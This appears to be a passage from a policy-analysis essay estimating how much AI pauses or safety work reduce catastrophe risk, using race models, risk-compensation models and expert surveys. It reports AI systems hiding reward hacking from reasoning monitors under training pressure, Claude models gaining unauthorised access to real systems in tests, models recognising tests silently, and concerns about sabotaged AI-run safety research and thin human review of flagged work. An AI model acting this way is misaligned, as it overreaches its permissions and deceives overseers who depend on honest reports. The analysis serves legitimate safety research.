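Others think a few years would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks that addressing some dangers other than an AI takeover would probably take a pause of several decades. For example, treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, and the concentration of power that AI brings may have no good solution.

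The table translates these views into safety progress rates. The halving in five years comes from the debate, and the other figures are illustrative.

| View | Translated into numbers | Safety progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay barely matters | Five years removes 1% of the risk | 0.2% |
| A well-timed pause helps greatly | Five years halves the risk | 13% |
| A year or two helps greatly | One or two years halves the risk | 29% to 50% |
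| Very low risk takes many years | Ten years cuts the risk from 20% to 1% | 26% |
| Very low risk takes decades | Thirty years cuts the risk from 20% to 1% | 10% |

Someone who wants a ten-year pause may therefore believe that safety research progresses fairly fast. If research cuts the risk by 26% a year, a one-year delay lowers a 20% risk by about five points, which is a large reduction but still leaves a risk of nearly 15%. Lifland and Amodei may disagree as much about how low the risk has to be as about how quickly research can lower it. A constant rate is a poor fit for the problems Dai raises, because a half-finished theory of consciousness might be useless.

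The value of extra time also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between problems that a careful, well-run company can solve and problems well beyond that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says that things look grim for everyone if alignment is the second kind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts that a good outcome is achievable but doesn't really argue for it.

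### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some safety problems only become serious in capable models. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers with only the older models could have predicted this trend but not measured it in the newer ones.

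Work on capabilities can also help safety researchers by accident. Early researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 at length but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, finds that with ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn. A pause on network design work might have prevented this gain in interpretability.

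Researchers can do a lot of safety research without a new frontier model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity, another tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 3.5, and the team released versions for open models that outsiders can study. Still, one of the tool's most useful findings came from a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In an audit before that model's release, the tool picked up cases where the model recognised a test but didn't say so.

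In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google also put training pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while talk of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

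Existing models also have many unsolved problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment flaws: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in its reports on earlier models, so researchers could have used a pause to work on them without training stronger models.

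Because monitorability has declined, estimates of the safety progress rate based on past models can mislead. Suppose a year of safety work lowers the risk by 20%, but the next generation of models is harder to monitor, which raises the risk by 15%. The risk then falls by only 8% between the two generations (0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92). A pause adds a year of safety work without adding a generation, so the right rate for it is 20%, provided the new methods still work on later models. If they don't, the right rate could be close to zero.

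### Time, researchers and computing power

A year of delay also helps more if safety research needs calendar time that money can't replace. One well-defined project at Anthropic took 229 days, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, 316 days after the start, but the company finished on 6 October.

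Anthropic evaluated its automated system by comparing it with bounties that ran for 144 days, from 20 April to 11 September. If the bounties couldn't have been shorter and doubling the staff had halved the project's other 85 days, the project would have finished only six weeks earlier. Many safety evaluations probably have a similar stage, where people have to wait to see what attackers or users do.

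Other research takes longer. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely, but Lindsey says it now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A one-year pause would allow roughly one round of the 6-to-18-month projects, while a six-week pause would be too short to start and finish any of them.

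Researchers had concluded that neural networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata argues that they misread the main evidence, and he thinks the outlook for understanding networks more fully is much better than they had feared. His essay is a working hypothesis, but if he is right, the field spent years building tools to separate concepts that were not very mixed together. A larger budget might only have paid for more of those tools, whereas extra time gives people a chance to notice the mistake.

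Computing power seems to be less of a constraint. Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less of it than frontier training does, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A pause may therefore help safety more by freeing researchers than by freeing chips.

In the running example, a year of delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, because the delay is treated only as another $10 billion of spending. If much of the work can't be hurried, a year of delay would reduce the risk more than the same $10 billion spent in a rush.

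### Research done by AI

AI systems could make a year of delay far more productive if they can do safety research themselves. The best evidence so far on their research ability concerns work that makes AI more capable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

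Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. A model is twice as efficient if it needs 10 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 20.

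This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which don't account for how much computing time the model used, have doubled every 14.6 months, and their growth has not sped up. At these rates, efficiency improves 16-fold in a year, while final scores less than double. For alignment, the trend in final scores may be the better guide, because researchers need results that no expert has reached yet, and reaching known results with less computing time is of limited help.

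The tasks also have quick, clear scores, which much of alignment research lacks. To test judgment in safety research directly, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for safety experiments and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly consistent. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so it may have done hardly better than chance.

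*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found weaknesses in models' research judgment, in four areas including machine learning systems and automated research. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers in those areas later published. The models identified the general directions fairly well but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This measure penalises good ideas that nobody has had yet, so it may understate what the models can do.

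Reports from inside the labs are hard to compare. Anthropic says that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To get this figure, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into 542 categories, and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. The 26% figure covers AI research in general, and a model that leads a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make it much faster. Google's October safety report found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it.

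If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, a pause becomes more valuable. Suppose dangerous AI is a year away, and AI then makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Dangerous AI now arrives in four months, and in that time safety researchers do only six months' worth of work at the old pace. That is half the work they would have done without the speedup, and they would need another four months to do the rest.

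Someone also has to check safety research done by AI, since a misaligned model could do it badly on purpose. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of AI work a week for further checks, of which people review only about 50. People might be able to review more during a pause, but automated research could produce work faster than they can check it.

### Whether labs use the time

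Even if extra time could make AI safer, a lab might spend it on products or on preparing to catch up. Amodei acknowledges that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Anthropic's record is mixed. It finished the red-teaming project early, but it also kept building stronger models with the alignment flaws it had previously described. Cheng points out that the company's public roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority safety goals, includes none for alignment.

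Problems can also go unnoticed for a long time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's first search missed one of the break-ins. The company had searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. In August, gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator, led it to a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, AI did most of the searching. The company scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

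Outsiders have so far had little chance to judge how well labs use their time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic now says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

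An estimate of the safety progress rate should account for the chance that labs waste the extra time. If a year of well-directed work would remove 20% of the risk, but there is a 50% chance that labs waste the year, the first year removes 10% of the risk in expectation.

### What rates the evidence allows

This evidence is consistent with a wide range of rates. One way to narrow it is to split the risk according to how quickly researchers can tell whether they are making progress. Suppose a quarter of the risk comes from problems with quick feedback, such as weak filters and poor security, and a year of extra work removes 20% to 50% of that part. Suppose the rest comes from problems with slow feedback, such as concealed wrong goals, and a year removes 0% to 20% of that part. The first year of delay would then remove between 5% and about 28% of the whole risk.

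A sceptic could reply that labs will fix the quick-feedback problems before launch anyway, because break-ins and misuse are bad for business. Extra time would then help only with the harder problems, and the rate could be close to zero. A reasonable working range is therefore about 1% to 30% a year. If the baseline risk is 20%, the first year of delay would remove between 0.2 and 6 percentage points.

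A rate below 1% would mean that another year of work does almost nothing to solve the hard problems. That is possible, but tools that can reveal information missing from a model's output make it less likely. A rate above 30% would mean that researchers can solve the hard problems about as quickly as Anthropic automated its search for weak filters. Known flaws persisted from one model to the next, which is evidence against this. Bostrom's burst of 70% a year applies to the first months after the dangerous system exists, so current evidence can't confirm it or rule it out.

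The rate is also likely to fall during a long pause. If a year of work removes half of the quick-feedback risk but only 5% of the rest, the first year removes 16% of the total risk and the sixth removes less than 6% of what remains. Applying the first-year rate to every year of a ten-year pause would therefore overstate its effect.

### How somebody could measure the rate

Nobody can observe the probability of catastrophe, and counting how often each generation of models misbehaves is an unreliable substitute. The models change along with the safety methods, and they may behave better when they recognise a test. In Google's training run, mentions of hacking fell by 61% while the cheating got worse.

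Different measures can also give conflicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models, but the reasoning of some new models is becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's four break-ins don't show a trend, because they all happened in tests from one outside partner whose system was mistakenly connected to the internet.

A better experiment would keep the model fixed. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden wrong goal, then ask teams to find it using only the tools available in a given year. If they repeated this every year with the same budget, the rise in the share of flaws found would measure progress in detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tried something similar for a single date. AI agents with their tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the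 model's training data.

The researchers would then have to test the same tools on the next generation of models. If a new tool finds 40% of the flaws that older tools missed in the current model but only 10% in the next one, three quarters of the apparent progress did not carry over. This matters for a pause because the dangerous system will be stronger than the models researchers study during the pause.

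Measuring the effect of an actual pause would also require comparing the lab that paused with a similar lab that didn't. Outside evaluators could list each lab's unsolved safety problems before the pause and check afterwards which ones it had solved. Anthropic's present delay would make a poor experiment because it is short and the company has moved staff to safety work at the same time. Even a good experiment would show only which problems were solved, so someone would still have to judge how much each one contributes to the risk of catastrophe.

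### When delay only postpones the catastrophe

Leaving rivals aside, the worst outcome of a pause is that the risk at launch stays the same however long people wait. This could happen if the safety methods they develop don't work on stronger systems, if nobody uses the time, or if alignment needs an insight that nobody reaches in the extra years. The pause would then only give people more years before the danger, while delaying any cures that AI would bring.

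In Bostrom's formula, the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the benefits of a successful launch. With no safety progress, the formula favours launching immediately unless the risk is above 97%, or above 33% if success would add only 20 years of life. Because the risk never changes in this case, a launch that is too risky now should be postponed forever.

The supporter of a pause in the online debate guessed that ordinary morality would favour an indefinite delay once the expected death toll reached 5% to 20% of the population. Bostrom's formula gives thresholds that low only if a successful launch adds about two to ten years of life. Someone who accepts those thresholds but expects much larger benefits must also care about something besides the life expectancy of people alive now, such as their children's future.

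An analyst who thinks delay might only postpone the risk should model that possibility as a separate scenario instead of lowering the rate of safety progress in every scenario. Suppose there is a 30% chance that delay changes nothing and a 70% chance that each year of delay removes 15% of the remaining risk. If the baseline risk is 20% in both cases, a ten-year delay reduces it by an average of 11.2 percentage points. Averaging the two rates first, to 10.5% a year, gives a reduction of 13.4 points.

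## How rivals' reactions can shrink or reverse the gain

The rates of safety progress above assume that other developers stay as careful as before, but they may become less careful. A lab that sees a rival catch up might cut its final safety tests from three months to three weeks, and a government that learns of a better alignment technique might launch a system it would otherwise have held back. Chevalier warns that other countries may also spend less on safety because somebody else is paying. Reactions like these can cancel the gain from a pause or a research programme, or turn it into a loss.

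### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*, which depends only on the winner's safety level.

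A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A can use some of its lead of 0.3 to take more precautions than B. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can overtake only by dropping its own level below 0.3, which gives it a payoff of less than 0.3. If B accepts defeat, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to gamble. But if A chose 0.7, B could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get from losing. The safest level at which A still wins is therefore:

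*winner's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If enmity were 1, A would choose a level of only 0.3, and the risk would be 70%.

Under the same formula, a badly timed pause could increase the risk. If A stops early, learns little and loses a third of its lead, its later safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the risk rises from 40% to 60%. A lab therefore has to compare what it learns during a pause with the precautions it could have taken later with the lead it lost.

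The table gives the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Here, adding teams or enmity always makes the race more dangerous. If instead each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, provided capability matters far more than corner-cutting (high μ). With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

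Information makes the race more dangerous too, since teams that know nothing, even about themselves, are always the most careful. Publishing test results or putting outside evaluators inside labs could therefore add to the danger, because it would tell rivals how close the race is. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that information can also reduce the danger, since an actor that overestimates its rival may cut corners needlessly, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

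The model is more useful for checking the direction of an effect than its size. An analyst can ask whether a proposed pause would change the leader's margin, the number of serious competitors, or how much they fear losing to each other. The percentages in the table don't belong in an estimate of AI risk, because they depend on an arbitrary value of μ and the model includes no regulators and no chance to reconsider.

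### When safer technology raises the total risk

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer technology by taking bigger risks with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time until the state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Before then, it can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

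In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and one state starts ahead. The table shows the model's solution for several levels of risk from the strongest version. Where several outcomes are stable, it shows the safest one.

| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
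|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, then deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy their strongest if tied | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

Safety research that cut the risk of the strongest version from 22% to 16% would make a disaster more than four times as likely. Even a cut to 6% would leave the total risk higher than it was at the start. Once both states are deploying their strongest versions, though, every further improvement lowers the total risk. Improving competitors' technology is therefore safest when they are reckless. Higher enmity makes states deploy their strongest versions at higher levels of risk, so safety research starts to reduce the total risk sooner, although the race as a whole becomes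 more dangerous.

A small calculation gives the general condition. Let *q* be the chance that somebody launches the powerful system, *p* the risk if they do, and *b* the risk if everybody takes the cautious option. If a safety technique lowers *p* from *p₀* to *p₁* and raises *q* from *q₀* to *q₁*, total risk goes up when:

*(q₁ − q₀) × (p₁ − b) > q₀ × (p₀ − p₁)*

The left side is the extra risk from launches that would not otherwise have happened, and the right side is the direct gain on launches that would have happened anyway. Suppose the technique cuts the risk of a launch from 20% to 12%, and the cautious option carries a 4% risk. If the chance of a launch was 20% without the technique, the direct gain is 1.6 percentage points, and the technique does harm if it raises that chance above 40%. If the chance was already 80%, the direct gain is 6.4 points, and even making launch certain would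 offset only 1.6 points of it.

The research group Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on a related model, thinks a full reversal is highly unlikely in practice. Its *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that a reversal in that model requires the safety gain to apply at every level of performance and the contest to pick its winner in a particular way. Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. But AI developers, unlike drivers, are racing each other for a decisive advantage, and that competition could wipe out the whole gain. A default estimate might therefore reduce the direct gain by some fraction and assign a small separate probability to a reversal.

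Reversal is also possible when one actor is more impatient than the rest. Under Binder's rule, with launch risk falling by a tenth each year, a planner who cares about humanity and sees a 0.1% yearly hazard launches once the risk falls to about 0.9%. A government that fears its own destruction in a war might count a yearly hazard of 1%, and would launch at 8.7%. If the risk is now 12% and somebody publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%, the government launches at once.

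Without the technique, the government would have reached its threshold in about three years anyway and launched at a risk of 8.7%. Publishing the technique therefore raises the risk only if something during those three years might have reduced it. If there was a 50% chance of an agreement that kept everyone waiting until the risk was 0.9%, the expected risk without publication was 4.8%, and publishing raises it by 3.2 points, to 8%.

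Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested the effect of changing the price that competing developers pay for computing power. They found that subsidizing only the more careful developer doesn't reliably make the race safer unless that developer is much more careful than its competitors.

### How a pause could do harm

A pause by a careful lab can hand the lead to a less careful one. In the race model, losing its lead also makes the careful lab less careful. Stafford and colleagues find an exception when the laggard hates losing and already has workable technology. Such a laggard may gamble because it is behind and would be more cautious if it caught up, so letting it catch up lowers the risk. If the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, or doesn't mind losing very much, it waits, and the wide gap is safer.

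Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many other ways a pause could backfire. Work could move into secret programmes or to less cooperative states. A national security exemption could shift it from civilian labs to the military, which faces less outside scrutiny and has more interest in destructive uses. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Unheeded warnings can do similar damage, because the people who gave them lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

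An international ban has its own dangers. Countries may cheat, or come into conflict by accusing each other of cheating. Strict enforcement could make the ban permanent or leave behind an apparatus of control that a government later abuses. And while a pause lasts, people remain exposed to misuse of existing AI, which better systems might have helped them resist. (Campaigns for a pause could also do some good if they fail, for instance by making governments more willing to pay for safety research as a milder alternative.)

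These dangers depend a lot on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a front-runner pausing while it is ahead, since this needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the US and China are level, neither has a lead to use, but they might still suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

Advocates of slowing down answer several of these objections by proposing a conditional pause. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This avoids giving anyone else the lead, but if every lab sets the same condition, each may wait for the others to start. It also depends on verification, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier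 lab. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for America racing to superintelligence because China will do so undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it raises the danger of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home. A state that puts its own survival first should then prefer not to race. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it leaves open what a government should do if the other side won't sign one.

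*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) looks for agreements that each side would keep out of self-interest. In its model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, so a deal that is possible this year may be impossible next year if the gap changes. The leader also has to choose what to share, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some safety research can advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information, with the danger varying by area.

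### What rivals have done

Governments have often accepted shared dangers to gain an advantage. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. He was wrong, but Stafford and colleagues report that physicists were still worried when they tested the bomb in July 1945. The United States had built it partly out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Later, President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, although he knew this made an accidental war more likely.

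But rivals have also restrained themselves. The Baruch Plan, a proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control, failed. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that test bans and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons eventually followed. Nuclear tests are much easier to detect from abroad than AI research, so an unverified AI agreement would probably break down sooner than the testing pause that began in 1958.

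AI companies have recently talked about slowing down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, within nine hours of Amodei's first essay on pacing, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed its direction. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government.

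They face strong pressure not to. Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Even an agreement to be careful may be illegal. Nine days after the endorsements, the press reported an antitrust suit accusing four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

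Anthropic wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. In May 2026 it argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. In his September essay, Amodei likewise argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Governments have taken smaller steps. Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. In early December, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Amodei in calling for limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

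All this makes it more plausible that rivals would match a pause, but endorsing one commits a company to little. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test. Whether competitors move their own training dates is stronger evidence than what their chief executives write.

### Entering a chance of harm

An analyst can estimate the harm from a less careful rival in two parts:

*added risk = rise in the chance that the rival launches first × extra risk of its launch*

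If a pause raises the chance that a rival launches first from 30% to 80%, and the rival's system would be ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the pause adds five percentage points of risk. If the rival would have launched first anyway, the pause adds no risk.

The estimate should then include the harmful case as a scenario with a negative value. Suppose the baseline risk is 20%, safety work removes 10% of that risk each year, and the leading lab, which is three months ahead, pauses for a year. The probabilities below are illustrative.

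| Rivals' reaction | Probability | Risk reduction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier labs join, with verification | 20% | 2 |
| Nobody joins or changes its precautions | 60% | 0.5 |
| A less careful lab gains the lead | 20% | −5 |

The pause lowers the risk in four cases out of five but raises it by 0.3 points on average. An analyst who assumed that a pause can at worst achieve nothing would enter zero for the bad case and report a reduction of 0.7 points.

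It is often easier to judge whether the chance of harm is above or below some limit than to put a number on it. The limit is:

*highest acceptable chance of harm = average gain / (average gain + average loss)*

The average gain in the cases where the pause helps is 0.875 points, so the limit is 0.875/5.875, or about 15%. Someone should favour this pause if they think the chance of a less careful lab gaining the lead is 10%, and oppose it if they think the chance is 25%.

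If the lab instead stops only when all the others verifiably do, the second and third rows become zero and the expected reduction is 0.4 points. The chance that everyone joins might be lower than 20% if nobody is willing to go first, but the expected effect stays positive as long as the agreement holds. A careless lab might cheat undetected and add the same five points of risk, but the agreement is still worth making if the chance of that is below 2/7, or about 29%. Better inspection lowers that chance, so it is worth paying for even if it makes no lab's AI any safer.

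## Asking experts and forecasters for the effect

An analyst can ask experts or forecasters directly for the risk reduction instead of calculating it from separate factors. Each respondent gives the probability of catastrophe with and without the action, and the difference is their estimate of the effect. This is quick, and respondents can draw on considerations that no formula includes. But small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, and surveys have rarely asked about a specific pause or safety budget.

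### Existing judgments

Some of the boldest estimates come from online forums. One participant guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Another replied that they put the total risk at not much above 10%, so they doubted that any action would lower it by that much.

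The two agreed on how much a pause has to achieve for someone who mainly cares about people alive today. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the COVID-19 pandemic, so a one-year pause should lower the risk by more than 0.7 points. The sceptic thought a pause might manage this, but doubted the reasons people had given. (Bostrom's bar of about 2.5 points is higher because his model assumes a higher yearly death rate.)

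In a separate discussion, a participant considered a stricter bar, under which each year of delay must reduce the risk by one percentage point, and still thought a delay of about ten years before wildly superhuman AI would probably be worthwhile. That implies a reduction of more than ten points. The same participant gave only about a 7% chance that the world's response would come close to what this view of the risk warrants.

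The formal surveys that come closest to measuring a policy's effect are in biosecurity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about two thirds of the risk.

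*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on AI risks more broadly. The experts compared business as usual with a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. On average, they estimated that these efforts would lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI within five years by eight percentage points, to 9%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the figure is no use for estimating extinction risk.

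The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe of this size a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held an AI policy workshop where participants forecast the effects of particular restrictions. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around their models, and a 67% chance if there were restrictions on how programs can call those models. Only five or six people answered a typical question.

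| Survey | Event | Less favourable case | More favourable case | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic in 2028 | 1.25% (AI helps novices) | 0.4% (safeguards added) | 0.85 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from misaligned AI within five years | 17% (business as usual) | 9% (pragmatic efforts) | 8 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (rapid progress) | 2% (slow progress) | 8 |
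| Metaculus | AI agents improve themselves | 90% (no restrictions) | 67% (restrictions) | 23 |

None of these surveys asked about a pause of a stated length or stated a safety budget. The 2026 panel's eight points may not apply to a pause. Progress might be slow because advanced AI is technically hard to build, and it would then probably stay slow after 2030, whereas a one-year pause ends after a year. With the five-year horizon that Saeri and colleagues used, a catastrophe postponed beyond that horizon can be counted as prevented.

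### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Forecasters usually give the risk *if a pause happens*. But worlds with a pause differ from worlds without one in other ways too. For example, an alarming AI accident makes a pause more likely and is also a sign that AI is dangerous. The Metaculus participants expected a similar link, giving US limits on training compute by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise.

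The table applies those two probabilities for a pause to 1,000 possible worlds. The other numbers are illustrative. An accident happens in 400 of the worlds. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 30% after an accident, and from 10% to 5% if there was no accident.

| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 120 worlds, 36 catastrophes (30%) | 280 worlds, 112 catastrophes (40%) |
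| No accident | 60 worlds, 3 catastrophes (5%) | 540 worlds, 54 catastrophes (10%) |
| All worlds | 180 worlds, 39 catastrophes (21.7%) | 820 worlds, 166 catastrophes (20.2%) |

The pause lowers risk whether or not there was an accident, but it looks slightly harmful in the totals because two thirds of the worlds with a pause had an accident, compared with about a third of the worlds without a pause. A forecaster who knew all these numbers would correctly report a higher risk given a pause, and an analyst who treated the difference in risk as the pause's effect would wrongly conclude that pausing increases risk.

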